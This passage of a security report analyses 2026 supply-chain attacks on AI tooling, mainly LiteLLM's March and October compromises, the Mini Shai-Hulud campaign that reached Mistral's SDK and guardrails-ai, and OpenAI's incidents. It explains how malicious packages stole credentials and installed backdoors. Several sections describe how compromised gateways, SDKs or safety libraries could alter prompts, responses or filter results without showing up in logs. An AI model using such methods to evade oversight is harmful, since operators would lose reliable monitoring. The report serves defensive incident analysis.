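| 11:58 | McMahon downloads the malicious package again and reports it to PyPI |
| 12:49 | Attackers close the GitHub warning |
| 12:58–13:01 | Attackers make 70 private repositories public |
| about 13:11 | PyPI quarantines LiteLLM |
| by 16:00 | PyPI and LiteLLM finish deleting both versions |

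PyPI's figure is more reliable. PyPI dates the first report to 1 hour 19 minutes after the first upload, which is 11:58, the same minute FutureSearch recorded its email. McMahon could still download the package at 11:58, so it could not have been in quarantine by 11:20, as LiteLLM's figure implies it was.

FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* puts the quarantine at 11:25, after 46 minutes, which contradicts the company's own record of the investigation. InfoQ read the 40 minutes as the time between the report and the quarantine, but PyPI puts that interval at 1 hour 12 minutes.

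Some of the longer estimates end at a different event. Xygeni's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* gives about five and a half hours because it counts until the deletion at around 16:00. Phoenix Security's *TeamPCP Attack day 6 Backdoors LiteLLM* gives about three hours to quarantine, fairly close to PyPI's figure. LiteLLM told users to check any installation made before 16:00, so people who followed its advice were covered despite the 40-minute figure. But a team that installed the package at 12:30 and read only that figure could have wrongly concluded that it was safe.

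### Stolen keys and a backdoor

Both versions searched the machine for passwords, SSH keys, cloud credentials and database logins. They also copied environment variables, where programs often keep their keys for model providers. The malware encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. If it was running under Kubernetes, a system for managing programs across many machines, it tried to spread to every machine in the cluster.

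The malicious code also tried to install a backdoor. The official advisory, reproduced in full in Schaumann's *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7* (2026), describes a background service disguised as system telemetry that contacted a server for instructions. Korolevski and Polkovnychenko found that the service contacted the server about every 50 minutes and could download and run any program the server specified. At the time of their analysis, the server was returning only a placeholder.

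No investigator reported altered prompts, model responses, filters, logs or monitoring in anyone's gateway. This is good evidence that the malware in the two packages did not make such changes itself, since several teams read its code and found that it stole data, spread and installed a backdoor. It is weaker evidence about what the attackers did afterwards. Version 1.82.7 ran inside the gateway, where requests and responses are readable, and the attackers could have used the backdoor to download code that changed them. Someone with a stolen administrator key could also have changed a gateway's settings without any malware. The published investigations do not describe anyone checking victims' gateways for such changes.

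### Downloads, exposure and confirmed victims

PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the two versions before the quarantine. FutureSearch counted 46,996 in the first 46 minutes alone. Neither number measures how many victims there were, partly because copies of the registry download every package automatically, as a contributor to the Python forum discussion *liteLLM compromised?* noted.

The best-known estimate of the damage comes from CloudSEK, which linked the attack to more than 2,500 organisations and about 434,000 automated build pipelines. CloudSEK calls these figures "reconstructed exposure" and says they don't prove that every organisation on its list was compromised. According to The Hacker News' *Malicious LiteLLM Releases Tied to Trivy Hack May Have Exposed 2,100+ Organizations*, CloudSEK built its dataset from roughly 434,000 files the attackers had captured, so the pipeline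 figure looks like a count of files. Many files could come from one organisation's builds.

The captured files suggest that the attackers took data, but it is less clear that they took it through LiteLLM. SecurityWeek added in an update that SOCRadar, another security company, believes most of the 2,500 organisations were affected earlier, probably through Trivy. If so, the number mainly reflects the wider campaign.

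Mercor, a startup that recruits experts to produce training data for AI companies, is the clearest outside victim. It confirmed a security breach linked to LiteLLM and called itself "one of thousands of companies" affected. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) lists this as the first confirmed disclosure by a victim. Lapsus$, an extortion group, said it had taken up to four terabytes from Mercor, including source code and database records, and published samples. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it was unclear how Lapsus$ had obtained the data, and that Mercor did not answer specific questions about the group's claims.

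BerriAI, which makes LiteLLM, also suffered direct harm. GitHub's event records, which Boost Security analysed, show Dholakia's account making 70 of the company's private repositories public in just over three minutes. Several had names that pointed to customers' production systems, and others held credentials. FutureSearch had to assume that the malware had copied the keys on McMahon's laptop, but in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) it called the damage minimal and said no user data had leaked.

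### Pinning, and why the official Docker image was safe

Hash pinning would have kept out both malicious versions for any developer who had recorded the hashes before the attack. Pinning an exact earlier version would also have worked here, because the attackers added new versions and left the old ones unchanged. A hash also protects developers if someone replaces a file under an existing version number, and PyPI advises them to pin both the version and the hash.

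Many installations had no such protection. LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installations a minute, and the malicious versions averaged about 780 a minute during the attack. PyPI concluded that 40% to 50% of installations were fetching the latest version. FutureSearch found that 88% of the 2,337 PyPI packages that list LiteLLM as a dependency allowed the malicious versions.

Pinning a dependency to a fixed version protects only the installation that uses the pin. FutureSearch's main project required an old version of LiteLLM and was unaffected, but an editor plugin on the same laptop didn't restrict the version and installed the malware. A library's developers can pin exact versions for their own builds, but people who install the library usually get whatever versions its published requirements allow. The package's list of contents included the malicious file's hash, so checking the package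 against that list would have found no mismatch.

The official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of the gateway, was unaffected because LiteLLM builds it from a fixed list of dependencies and does not use the two malicious PyPI packages. People were at risk if they built their own image that day and let it install the latest LiteLLM, or if they used the official image for the gateway but had the PyPI package in another application.

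Pinning only partly explains why the Docker image was safe. Dholakia and Jaff say the credentials for publishing Docker images were in the same exposed environment as the PyPI token. An attacker with those credentials could have tried to publish a malicious image, and pinned dependencies would not have prevented that. LiteLLM later checked its published images from 1.78.0 to 1.82.3 and found that all of them matched the source. The image's users were therefore safe partly because the attackers chose to publish only on PyPI.

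### Waiting before installing a new version

PyPI recommends a "dependency cooldown", a setting that makes the installer ignore very recent releases, and gives three days as an example. Even a one-day delay would have kept out both malicious versions of LiteLLM and the malicious version of Telnyx, another package in the same campaign. PyPI quarantined the Telnyx release after 3 hours 42 minutes.

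A delay helps only if somebody finds the malware during it. McMahon found the malware because it crashed his laptop. If everyone had waited three days, he would have had no crash to investigate on the first morning. PyPI expects security researchers, who regularly scan new packages, to find malware in that time. That is plausible, since they can examine a package without installing it on a working machine, but this case doesn't show how quickly they would have found this malware. Less noticeable malware could have gone undetected for longer than the delay, as the XZ backdoor would have.

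A delay also holds back urgent security fixes, although two common update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, exempt those by default. A delay doesn't help when an attacker redirects an old version label to new code, as happened with Trivy's companion tool. Aqua Security advises users of that tool to specify the exact source commit instead of a version label. For most users of LiteLLM on 24 March, however, a short delay would have been the easiest effective protection, because it needed no change by LiteLLM and would have covered indirect dependencies if set for the whole machine.

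### Trusted Publishing and attestations

FutureSearch wrote that Trusted Publishing "would have prevented this", because the attackers would have had to compromise an approved build workflow as well as a token. It would certainly have made the attack harder, because LiteLLM could have revoked the stolen token that let the attackers upload files directly.

But the claim is too strong. The attackers also controlled Dholakia's GitHub account and could change repositories with it. They might have been able to start or alter an approved workflow unless another person had to approve each release. To use Trusted Publishing, LiteLLM would also have had to publish from a different service, because its build system ran on CircleCI, which is not among the four services PyPI lists as supported. LiteLLM adopted Trusted Publishing after the attack, but in October it reported that its own pipeline had built,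 signed and published another malicious release.

Provenance attestations could have shown that the March packages came from outside the usual build process, but only if users expected an attestation and refused releases without one. LiteLLM was still publishing with a stored token, so a missing attestation would not have distinguished the malicious versions from its ordinary releases. If the project had already been publishing attestations, their sudden absence would have been a useful warning.

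### Comparing the packages with the repository

Comparing the uploaded files with the repository would have given the clearest result. The repository had no release or tag (the label that marks a version's source code) for either malicious version, and it did not contain the malicious code. LiteLLM is mostly readable Python, so a reviewer could have compared the files directly. A normal reproducible build would have been impossible because there was no source version to build from.

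A missing tag could be an innocent mistake or a delay, so an automatic check could hold the package until the tag appeared and then compare the files. This would have stopped both March releases, unless the attackers had used Dholakia's account to add the malicious code and a tag to the repository. Doing so would have left a public change for reviewers to find.

After the attack, LiteLLM compared each release from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6 with its source commit, searched for traces of the malware, and found them all clean. On the day of the attack, McMahon looked for the missing source only after Claude Code had found the malicious file on his laptop.

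## The May 2026 package attack that reached Mistral's SDK

Seven weeks after the March attack on LiteLLM, a self-spreading attack called Mini Shai-Hulud put malicious code into more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages, by LiteLLM's count. One of the PyPI packages was the SDK for calling models from Mistral, a French AI company, and the malicious code was in version 2.4.6. The other was guardrails-ai, a library that applies safety checks to AI applications. The Stack reported that Aikido, the security company LiteLLM credits with discovering the campaign, found at least 169 packages and 373 malicious versions.

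### How the attack got into TanStack

TanStack is an open-source project that makes libraries for web applications. On 11 May, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages within about six minutes. TanStack's *Postmortem* found that the attackers had run their own code inside the project's release workflow and had not stolen an npm token.

The attacker first proposed a change to TanStack's public code. One of the project's automated checks built the proposed change without waiting for approval, which ran the attacker's code. The code left altered files in a cache, a store of downloaded packages that later builds reuse to save time. The attacker then removed the changes from the proposal and closed it. Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer merged an unrelated fix, which started the release workflow. The workflow loaded the altered cache. The attacker's code then took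 the short-lived publishing credential from the machine's memory and uploaded the malicious packages.

TanStack used Trusted Publishing, which FutureSearch had said would have prevented the March attack on LiteLLM. With Trusted Publishing, there was no long-lived token for the attackers to steal. But any code running in the registered workflow could obtain a credential, and nobody had to review individual releases.

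The malicious code broke the workflow's tests, so the workflow skipped its normal publishing step, but the attackers' uploads didn't depend on that step. An outside researcher posted an analysis at about 19:50 UTC, half an hour after the first upload. TanStack had no alerts of its own and thinks it was lucky, because an attacker who left the tests working could have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

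Outside researchers found the malware quickly, which supports PyPI's argument for waiting before installing new versions. In March, discovery had depended on a laptop crashing. A one-day delay would have kept out the TanStack packages, and probably a somewhat less noticeable attack too.

Removing the packages took longer than finding them. npm does not let maintainers withdraw a version that other packages depend on, so for most of the packages TanStack could only post a warning and ask npm's staff to remove the files. People could still install the packages until the staff removed them.

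### From TanStack to Mistral

The malware ran when someone installed an affected TanStack package. It collected cloud, GitHub, npm and SSH credentials and then published infected versions of other packages the victim maintained, according to TanStack's advisory, OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026). Developers' machines and build systems often hold such credentials, so one installation could infect many other packages.

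The table shows the releases at TanStack and the two AI projects.

| Package | Malicious versions | Available (UTC) | When the malicious code ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| TanStack, npm | 84 | From 19:20 on 11 May | On installation |
| Mistral SDK, npm | 9 | 22:45 on 11 May to 01:53 on 12 May | Never, because a file was missing |
| Mistral SDK, PyPI | 1 | From the first hour of 12 May until after 03:00 | When a program loaded the SDK on Linux |
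| guardrails-ai, PyPI | 1 | From about 01:00 on 12 May | When a program loaded the library |

The first malicious versions of Mistral's packages appeared more than an hour and a half after TanStack had warned the public. By then the malware may already have taken the credentials it needed. Mistral (2026) traced the incident to a developer's device and found no impact on its infrastructure.

The nine npm versions of the SDK were harmless in practice, so the total number of packages in the campaign overstates the damage. But when an application loaded the PyPI version, 2.4.6, on Linux, which most servers run, it started a background process that searched for credentials.

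According to Mistral's advisory for the Python package, published in GitLab's *GHSA-wx9m-wx4f-4cmg* (2026), the repository had no tag, commit or release run for version 2.4.6. The upload had bypassed Mistral's normal release process, which also used Trusted Publishing. Mistral did not say in its statements how the attackers gained the right to publish, but the most likely explanation is a credential stolen from the developer's device. Comparing the packages with their repositories would have exposed both this release and the malicious LiteLLM releases in March.

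### Malicious code in a safety library

guardrails-ai is itself a tool for oversight. Gurucul, a security company, describes it as software that enforces safety controls and policy checks on applications built with AI models. Gurucul traces the compromise to an employee's stolen GitHub token.

The maintainers' advisory, OSV's *GHSA-xmpw-2vmm-p4p6* (2026), reports that researchers identified the malicious version, 0.10.1, within about two hours and PyPI then quarantined the project. The maintainers saw no requests to their servers from the malicious version and no evidence that anyone had taken user data through their systems. But the malware ran on users' machines and did not need to contact the maintainers' servers. The maintainers therefore told anyone who had installed it to treat the machine as potentially compromised, and cancelled all the API keys for two of their services.

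Neither the advisory nor Gurucul reports that the attackers changed the library's safety checks. They could have changed them, because their code ran in the same program. An application could then have kept reporting that responses had passed the checks, even though the malicious code was deciding the results.

The quarantine also hindered oversight by blocking the clean versions of guardrails-ai along with the malicious one. The maintainers told users to install version 0.10.0 from GitHub until PyPI lifted the quarantine. A team that reinstalls its dependencies for every deployment would have had to do this, delay the deployment, or run without the filter.

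### What a compromised SDK can reach

A gateway is usually a separate server that many applications share, while an SDK runs inside each application with that application's permissions. If a customer-service application can look up orders and issue refunds, malicious code in its SDK could do both without sending a request to a model, so a gateway would have nothing to record.

The SDK also handles each request before the gateway does. Malicious code in the SDK could copy a prompt and send it elsewhere, or change the prompt before the gateway's filter checks it. The gateway would accurately log the altered prompt. The code could also change a response after the gateway's filter approves it and before the application acts on it. The gateway's log and the provider's log would match, and neither would show the change.

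Comparing the provider's records with the developer's is less reliable here than with a compromised gateway, because the malicious code may be able to alter the application's records. The gateway's log would still help, since code in the SDK can't ordinarily rewrite it. Investigators could compare that log with any separate record of what the application did.

A gateway also limits some of the damage from a bad SDK. If the application has only a virtual key, a thief gets that key's budget and model permissions, and an administrator can cancel the virtual key without replacing the organisation's provider key. An organisation probably knows where its gateways are, but finding every copy of a bad SDK is harder because it may be in dozens of applications. Mistral told users to look for the malicious versions in build files, container images, package caches and private copies of the registry,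 as well as in running programs.

All of this is possible with a compromised SDK. Mistral reported that the malicious Python package stole credentials, but did not report altered prompts, responses or tool calls.

LiteLLM was unaffected because it calls Mistral's API directly and never loads Mistral's SDK. If two applications had used the same Mistral model on 12 May, one through the SDK and one through LiteLLM, only the first would have run the malware. LiteLLM did warn users who had separately installed version 2.4.6 of the SDK for their own code. Applications that used only Mistral's SDK had likewise been safe from the malicious LiteLLM releases in March.

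### Valid attestations on malicious packages

The malicious TanStack packages carried valid provenance attestations, which correctly named TanStack's repository, its release workflow and the build service. SLSA (2026), the project behind the grading framework for such attestations, concludes that those on the malicious packages were indistinguishable from those on legitimate releases. A user who checked that each package came from the expected repository and workflow would have accepted all 84 versions.

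Some reports said the packages met SLSA's Build Level 3. According to SLSA, npm's built-in attestations reach only Level 2, which does not require the build service to isolate builds. Level 3 prohibits one build from altering a cache that another build uses, so SLSA argues that a build service meeting Level 3 would have stopped this attack.

That seems right for the route the attackers took through the cache. But SLSA acknowledges that Level 3 does not cover the unsafe setting that let a stranger's proposed code run.

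SLSA has separate requirements for recording how source code was reviewed and approved. Those records would probably have looked normal here too, because no maintainer had merged the attacker's code.

Other checks would have shown that something was wrong:

- Both workflow runs ended in failure, yet new packages appeared on npm during them. SLSA says that an alert for this combination would have detected the attack within minutes, although the usual tools for checking attestations don't look at whether a run succeeded.
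- An independent rebuild would not have used the altered cache, so its result would have differed from the published package.
- Each malicious package contained an extra file of about 2.3 megabytes that its list of contents did not mention. A comparison with the repository should have revealed it.

Rebuilding would have been the most general of these checks, but many npm packages still don't rebuild identically, for harmless reasons such as differing timestamps. Someone would have had to examine the mismatch, though a large, deliberately unreadable file would have been hard to mistake for a harmless difference.

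### What npm changed

On 19 May, npm cancelled every access token that could publish packages without two-factor authentication, a second login step such as a code from a phone. This disabled tokens that the malware could have stolen from developers, but it would not have stopped the original attack on TanStack, which didn't use one. VPNCentral's *npm resets bypass-2FA tokens after Mini Shai-Hulud supply chain attack* reports that some automated releases stopped working until maintainers replaced their tokens.

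Three days later npm made staged publishing generally available. It holds a new release in a queue until a maintainer approves it (GitHub, *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm*, 2026). This addresses TanStack's complaint that Trusted Publishing involved no review of each release. If TanStack had required approval, its maintainers would have found 84 unexpected versions in the queue. A maintainer could still approve a malicious release that arrived alongside an expected one, especially if the malicious release's attestation looked normal.

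npm also restricted what the remaining tokens could do. Under the rules in GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026), a token that skips two-factor authentication can no longer create other tokens, add maintainers or change a package's Trusted Publishing settings. Previously, a thief with one leaked token could have used it to take over an account.

Since September, maintainers have been able to approve a staged package only after npm has scanned it for malware, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026). The same update lets maintainers register several release workflows for one package. Some had kept a long-lived token because npm previously accepted only one workflow, and they no longer need to.

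These changes apply to npm, so they would not have directly blocked the malicious Python versions of Mistral's SDK and guardrails-ai. They could have helped only by making it harder for the campaign to spread from npm.

### What AI developers found on their own systems

OpenAI reported two incidents in six weeks. The first began on 31 March with an attack on Axios, a JavaScript library for sending web requests. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Impacted by North Korea-Linked Axios Supply Chain Hack* reports that Axios has more than 100 million downloads a week and that security experts attributed the attack to North Korean hackers, who had taken over a lead maintainer's npm account.

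OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) says that the workflow that signs the company's macOS applications downloaded and ran a malicious version of Axios. The workflow had access to the certificate that identifies ChatGPT Desktop, the coding agent Codex and other programs as genuine OpenAI software. OpenAI concluded from the timing that the malware had probably not taken the certificate, but replaced it anyway. The company found no evidence that anyone had accessed user data or altered its software.

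An attacker could use a stolen signing certificate to undermine oversight by making a fake copy of Codex look genuine. A developer who installed the copy would see approval prompts written by the attacker. OpenAI found no such software. It also arranged for Apple to stop approving new software signed with the old certificate, so macOS would have blocked a fake copy by default.

OpenAI blamed a misconfigured signing workflow, which referred to an outside component by a label that the component's owner could move to new code, and which set no minimum age for new packages. LiteLLM's build system had a similar weakness in March, when it installed Trivy without specifying a fixed version.

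OpenAI then began setting a minimum package age and introducing software to check where packages came from, but the TanStack attack came before it had finished. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the malware reached two employees' devices that did not yet have the new settings. From there, the attackers took a limited number of credentials from internal code repositories. These repositories also held signing certificates, so for the second time in about a month, OpenAI replaced its certificates and asked macOS users to update.

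OpenAI says the new settings would have prevented the download. The minimum age requirement would have blocked the packages because they were only hours old. A provenance check alone might have accepted them, since their attestations were valid.

OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had misused the stolen credentials, accessed customer data or changed its published software. An outside forensics firm took part in both investigations, but the statements come from the company under investigation and don't list the logs the investigators examined.

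The campaign also affected Grafana Labs, which makes software for monitoring computer systems. Its investigation found that the attackers had reached its GitHub environment but not its cloud service or customers' production systems. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) reports that Mandiant, a security company hired for an independent audit, found no evidence of tampering with Grafana Labs' code. Such tampering could have spread to the monitoring its customers rely on.

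## LiteLLM, October 2026: a malicious release signed by the official pipeline

On 21 October 2026, LiteLLM's release pipeline, the automated system that builds and publishes new versions, produced a malicious version of the gateway. In March, attackers had bypassed the pipeline by uploading packages with an exposed token, as PyPI (2026) reported. LiteLLM then rebuilt the pipeline with several of the standard defences. The October attacker took over the rebuilt pipeline, so the malicious version, 1.107.0, came from the official source and had a genuine signature.

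### What LiteLLM promised after March

On 27 March, three days after the first attack, Dholakia and Jaff set out a plan to run tests, security scans and publishing in separate environments, so that a compromised scanner could no longer read publishing credentials. The company had already replaced the exposed keys, deleted roughly 6,000 open branches of its code and pinned the versions of the outside components in its GitHub workflows.

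The new pipeline went live on 30 March. Dholakia wrote in *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* that publishing now had its own repository, separate from testing, and that uploads to PyPI used Trusted Publishing. The pipeline also signed container images, the ready-to-run copies of the gateway, with the tool Cosign. On Docker Hub, nobody could move a version label to a different image after publication. Provenance attestations were planned but not yet in place.

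Dholakia and Jaff said users would be able to verify independently that a release came from LiteLLM. They wanted releases to be safe even if someone stole registry credentials, altered files in a registry or moved a version label. In each case, the attacker either interferes with a release after the pipeline has finished or bypasses the pipeline. Dholakia and Jaff did not list an attacker who controls the pipeline. Dholakia still hoped the changes would let users be confident that the releases were "safe and from us".

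### From an exposed key to the owner's account

The October attack began on 27 May, when, according to Wang, LiteLLM accidentally put a configuration file in a public repository. The file contained an administrative key to the company's installation of LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental system in which AI agents write code changes and submit them for review.

The company noticed quickly and deleted the file about three hours later. It also recorded that it needed to revoke the exposed keys, but nobody revoked this one. Wang first wrote that the company had overwritten the faulty commit, which would have made the key harder to find. The corrected report says the commit stayed in the repository's public history until 22 October, almost five months after the mistake.

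On 10 October, an attacker used the key to take control of the agent platform and found a GitHub token there. The agents needed a token to submit their changes, and one limited to a few repositories would have been enough. But the company had given the platform a token that belonged to the owner of its entire GitHub organisation. The token had no limits of its own, and GitHub did not require a second login step before sensitive changes made with it.

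The attacker used the owner's access to extract more credentials from the company's automated builds, including tokens for two engineers with maintainer rights. The attacker also got into several other internal systems and, Wang says, looked mainly for keys to model providers.

LiteLLM took two days to establish this sequence. On the day of the attack, the company believed that the attacker had found a developer's token in the logs of an internet-facing LiteLLM installation, according to *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a summary by the Korean PyTorch community PyTorchKR.

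### How one account overrode the release controls

The release workflow could originally build only from repositories in LiteLLM's own GitHub organisation, BerriAI. The attacker had copied LiteLLM to a lookalike organisation, Berri-AI, and needed the workflow to accept the copy. Branch protection, a set of rules on who may change a repository, rejected the attacker's change to the workflow. The rules required a formal proposal, two passing checks and approval from the person responsible for the workflow. The attacker then overrode them with the organisation owner's token.

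A release also needed human approval. Normally, an authorised engineer starts it, and it is approved from a special account that works only on a physical device in LiteLLM's office. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed this requirement to publish fixes more often, so any engineer could start a release and any other could approve it. The attacker had tokens for two engineers, and used one to start the release and the other to approve it.

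Wang adds that the attacker could have used the owner's token to relax or remove the device requirement. Wang thinks the attacker used separate accounts because changing the rules would have left more conspicuous entries in the audit log. The device might therefore have led to earlier detection, but it would not have reliably blocked the release.

LiteLLM wrote on the day of the attack that the attacker had to get past "multiple independent security controls". Wang's later description suggests the controls were much less independent. The owner of the GitHub organisation could override branch protection and change the approval requirement, so both controls depended on the security of one account. Trusted Publishing depended on it too, because PyPI accepts an upload from the registered workflow regardless of who changed that workflow or why.

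Separating the release repository from the test repository had been a sensible response to March, but it did little against someone who owned both.

### Time online, downloads and stolen credentials

LiteLLM learned of the malicious release shortly before 13:00 UTC, about 80 minutes after it was published. PyTorchKR credits the first report to Upwind, a security company that posted its analysis on LiteLLM's GitHub page. Outside researchers found the malware, as they did with TanStack in May.

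It was not yet six in the morning in California. LiteLLM had to wake the people who had access to its Docker registry, so the images there stayed available longest. PyTorchKR gives these times for 21 October:

| Registry | Malicious version available (UTC) | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| PyPI | 11:39 to 13:23 | 1 hour 43 minutes |
| GitHub's container registry | 11:46 to 13:51 | 2 hours 4 minutes |
| Docker Hub | 11:46 to 14:20 | 2 hours 33 minutes |

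The labels "latest", "main-latest" and "main-stable" on both container registries also pointed to the malicious image. These labels are supposed to move with each release, so the rule against moving version labels did not cover them. Anyone who had explicitly chosen an earlier version was safe, as were enterprise customers who used LiteLLM's private registry, which never received the malicious version.

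Wiz's figure of about 49,000 downloads comes from ClickPy, a service that counts downloads from PyPI. Like the March download counts, it includes automated downloads and is a poor measure of the number of victims. It also leaves out everyone who ran one of the container images.

Martin reports that within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon Web Services logins to see which AI models the accounts could use. A team that heard about the release at 13:00 had roughly three hours to replace its Amazon keys before this testing began. Wiz said the activity matched "LLMjacking", in which criminals run AI models on other people's cloud accounts and leave them with the bill. By 26 October, no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

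Stolen provider keys also weaken oversight, even if the thief never touches the gateway's filters or logs. Someone with a company's cloud login can call models directly, and the company's gateway will have no record of those calls.

### What a careful user would have seen

Suppose a user had decided to check 1.107.0 thoroughly before installing it. Most of the usual checks would have given a reassuring answer.

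| Check | Result for 1.107.0 |
|---|---|
| Does the public repository have a tag for this version? | Yes, and the tagged source was clean |
| Did the upload come through LiteLLM's pipeline? | Yes |
| Is the container image's signature valid? | Yes |
| Do the files match the package's own list of contents? | Yes, because the list included the malicious files |
| Does the package match the tagged source? | No |
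| Does the package contain files that are missing from the public source? | Yes, three |

Unlike the March releases, 1.107.0 had a tag, so a policy that required only a tag would have accepted it. To catch the malicious release, the user would have had to compare the contents.

*Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) describes such a comparison by the security company SafeDep. PyPI offered this version as a source archive and as seven ready-to-install packages for different systems. The malicious files were in all seven packages but not in the source archive, where the only visible trace was one extra line in the build settings. No public commit in LiteLLM's repository contained that line.

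The comparison also found harmless differences. The tag for 1.107.0 pointed to source labeled version 1.108.0. The source archive was closer to a commit made almost two hours later, but differed from it in five files. Four of those edits were innocent and also appeared in clean LiteLLM releases. An automatic rule that required an exact match with the tag would have rejected 1.107.0, but it might well have rejected genuine releases too, and a user who had seen several false alarms could have approved this release anyway.

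Listing the package's files would have given a clearer answer than comparing everything. The package contained three extra files with no source in the public repository, which is hard to explain innocently. An independent rebuild from the official repository would not have produced them.

The order of the checks also matters. In its current *Docker Image Security Guide*, LiteLLM advises users to verify a new image's signature, test the image in a staging environment (a trial copy of the live system) and then deploy it. A team that followed this advice on 21 October would have confirmed the signature and then run the malware in staging, where it could have stolen any credentials it found. The staging test would have protected the live system only if the team had noticed something wrong and the two systems did not share keys.

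### What a provenance record would have contained

One might expect a provenance attestation for 1.107.0 to have named the lookalike repository. PyPI's standard publish attestation would not have done so.

That attestation contains the published file's name and hash. An accompanying certificate identifies the workflow behind the upload, including the workflow's repository and the exact commit it ran from. If a project keeps its source code in the same repository, as many do, these details also identify the source. LiteLLM had deliberately separated the two. Its workflow was in a private repository called project-releaser and fetched LiteLLM's source from elsewhere during the build.

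An attestation for 1.107.0 would therefore have correctly listed project-releaser and the workflow. It would not have listed the lookalike organisation, just as the attestation for an ordinary release would not have listed LiteLLM's real source repository.

It is uncertain whether 1.107.0 had such an attestation. In March, Dholakia listed provenance as future work, but PyPI's usual upload tool for GitHub creates publish attestations by default for projects that use Trusted Publishing. If LiteLLM's pipeline created one, Rekor, a public log of signing events, should still have a record of it even though PyPI has removed the release.

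The usual policy for verifying attestations checks that a release came from the expected repository and workflow, and 1.107.0 would have passed. A stricter policy could accept only workflow commits that someone had already approved. It would have stopped this release, because the attacker's change to the workflow would have produced a new commit. It would also have stopped the first release after every legitimate change to project-releaser, and outside users could not have examined those changes because the repository was private.

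The SLSA project's fuller provenance format can record the settings someone chose when starting a build, which were missing here. SLSA advises anyone checking the record to reject settings they don't recognise. The attacker had added a setting for choosing the source organisation. A complete record would have included that setting, and a program comparing "Berri-AI" with "BerriAI" would have detected the hyphen, which an engineer might miss.

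Even this would have depended on how the attacker changed the workflow, because someone who can rewrite a workflow can make it use a different source without adding a visible setting. SLSA's format can also list the code that a build fetched, but even Build Level 3 does not require that list to be complete. A strict policy could probably have rejected this release if LiteLLM had published detailed enough records, but a more careful attacker with the same access might have evaded it.

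### Ultralytics, December 2024

The attack on the computer-vision package ultralytics shows how provenance can help after a compromise. PyPI's December 2024 analysis describes two rounds of malicious releases within a few days.

In the first round, the attacker exploited a weakness in the project's GitHub workflow and altered a cache that the release build used. The workflow then published versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 with a cryptocurrency miner inside. The project used Trusted Publishing, and these releases had valid attestations because the official workflow had produced them. The attack on TanStack in May 2026 used a similar method.

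The attacker uploaded the second round, versions 8.3.45 and 8.3.46, with an old PyPI token. The project had never revoked the token, which it had probably created before adopting Trusted Publishing. These uploads did not go through the workflow, so they had no attestations, and PyPI found no matching activity in the repository.

A user whose installer insisted on an attestation from the ultralytics workflow would have rejected the second pair of releases and accepted the first.

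LiteLLM's October attacker went further than the first-round attacker at ultralytics, who corrupted a cache used by the project's own release workflow. The LiteLLM attacker rewrote the workflow and chose the source it built. The cache isolation in SLSA's Build Level 3 could have prevented the first-round attack on ultralytics, but it would have made no difference at LiteLLM, because even a perfectly isolated build would have compiled the attacker's source.

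Both projects made the mistake of leaving an old credential working after they had replaced it or decided to revoke it. Ultralytics' token could publish directly to PyPI, whereas LiteLLM's key opened an agent platform that seemed unconnected to releases, which may be partly why nobody treated revoking it as urgent.

### Did signing and provenance fail?

Users could reasonably say that the signatures failed. LiteLLM had encouraged people to check them so that they could trust its releases, and the malicious images passed. Company servers set to refuse any LiteLLM image without a valid signature would have accepted 1.107.0 automatically, and the people responsible for those servers might have worried less about the upgrade because the check was in place.

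Defenders of provenance can answer that it is only meant to record a package's origin, which it did correctly in this case. A signature check also protects users from other attacks, such as an image that someone built on a private machine and uploaded with a stolen registry password. The October attacker's takeover of the pipeline is some evidence that easier routes were closed, though the attacker may simply have used the available access.

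Provenance also helps investigators. At ultralytics, the attestations on the first two releases pointed to the workflow, and their absence from the other two pointed to a token, so investigators could consider the two pairs separately. The signature on LiteLLM 1.107.0 was less informative because LiteLLM signed images with a stored key. Either the pipeline had signed the image, or someone had stolen the key and signed it elsewhere. Theft was a serious possibility because the attacker had been extracting secrets from LiteLLM's builds.

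Provenance could have identified the workflow and perhaps the account that started it, but no form of provenance would have led investigators back to the configuration file in May. The account belonged to a real engineer who had not started the workflow. Wang's team had to trace the stolen tokens through the company's other systems.

The defenders have the stronger technical argument, but LiteLLM promised more than the technology could provide. A signature supports the claim that a release came from LiteLLM, but not that it is safe. Even the claim about origin becomes weak when an outsider controls the pipeline, as with 1.107.0, which LiteLLM's system built although nobody at LiteLLM had decided to release it.

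### Which later changes would have stopped the attack

LiteLLM first locked its public registries and removed every member from its GitHub organisation except one account that it was confident the attacker had not reached. It then began revoking every token for every internal system and vendor. Replacing all these credentials in May would have been excessive, but revoking the one exposed key would have closed the route the attacker took. A token with narrower permissions on the agent platform would probably have been enough too, because the attacker could then have interfered with a few repositories but not overridden the release controls.

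The company replaced its image-signing key on 23 October. It now tells users to trust the old key only for images published before 1.107.0. Users therefore also need to check when an image was published, because the attacker could have signed a later one with the old key.

LiteLLM published the replacement key on GitHub, where the attacker had just held owner privileges, so a cautious user would have wanted to confirm the key somewhere else. On 30 October, LiteLLM added the new key's fingerprint to its incident post and said that GitHub now showed the commit containing the key as verified. Users who trusted LiteLLM's website could then check the key against the fingerprint there.

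Since 15 November, LiteLLM has used keyless signing. Each release run gets a short-lived certificate from Sigstore, a public signing service, and the pipeline no longer has a permanent signing key. The certificate identifies LiteLLM's release workflow on the main branch of project-releaser. The signature goes into the Rekor log.

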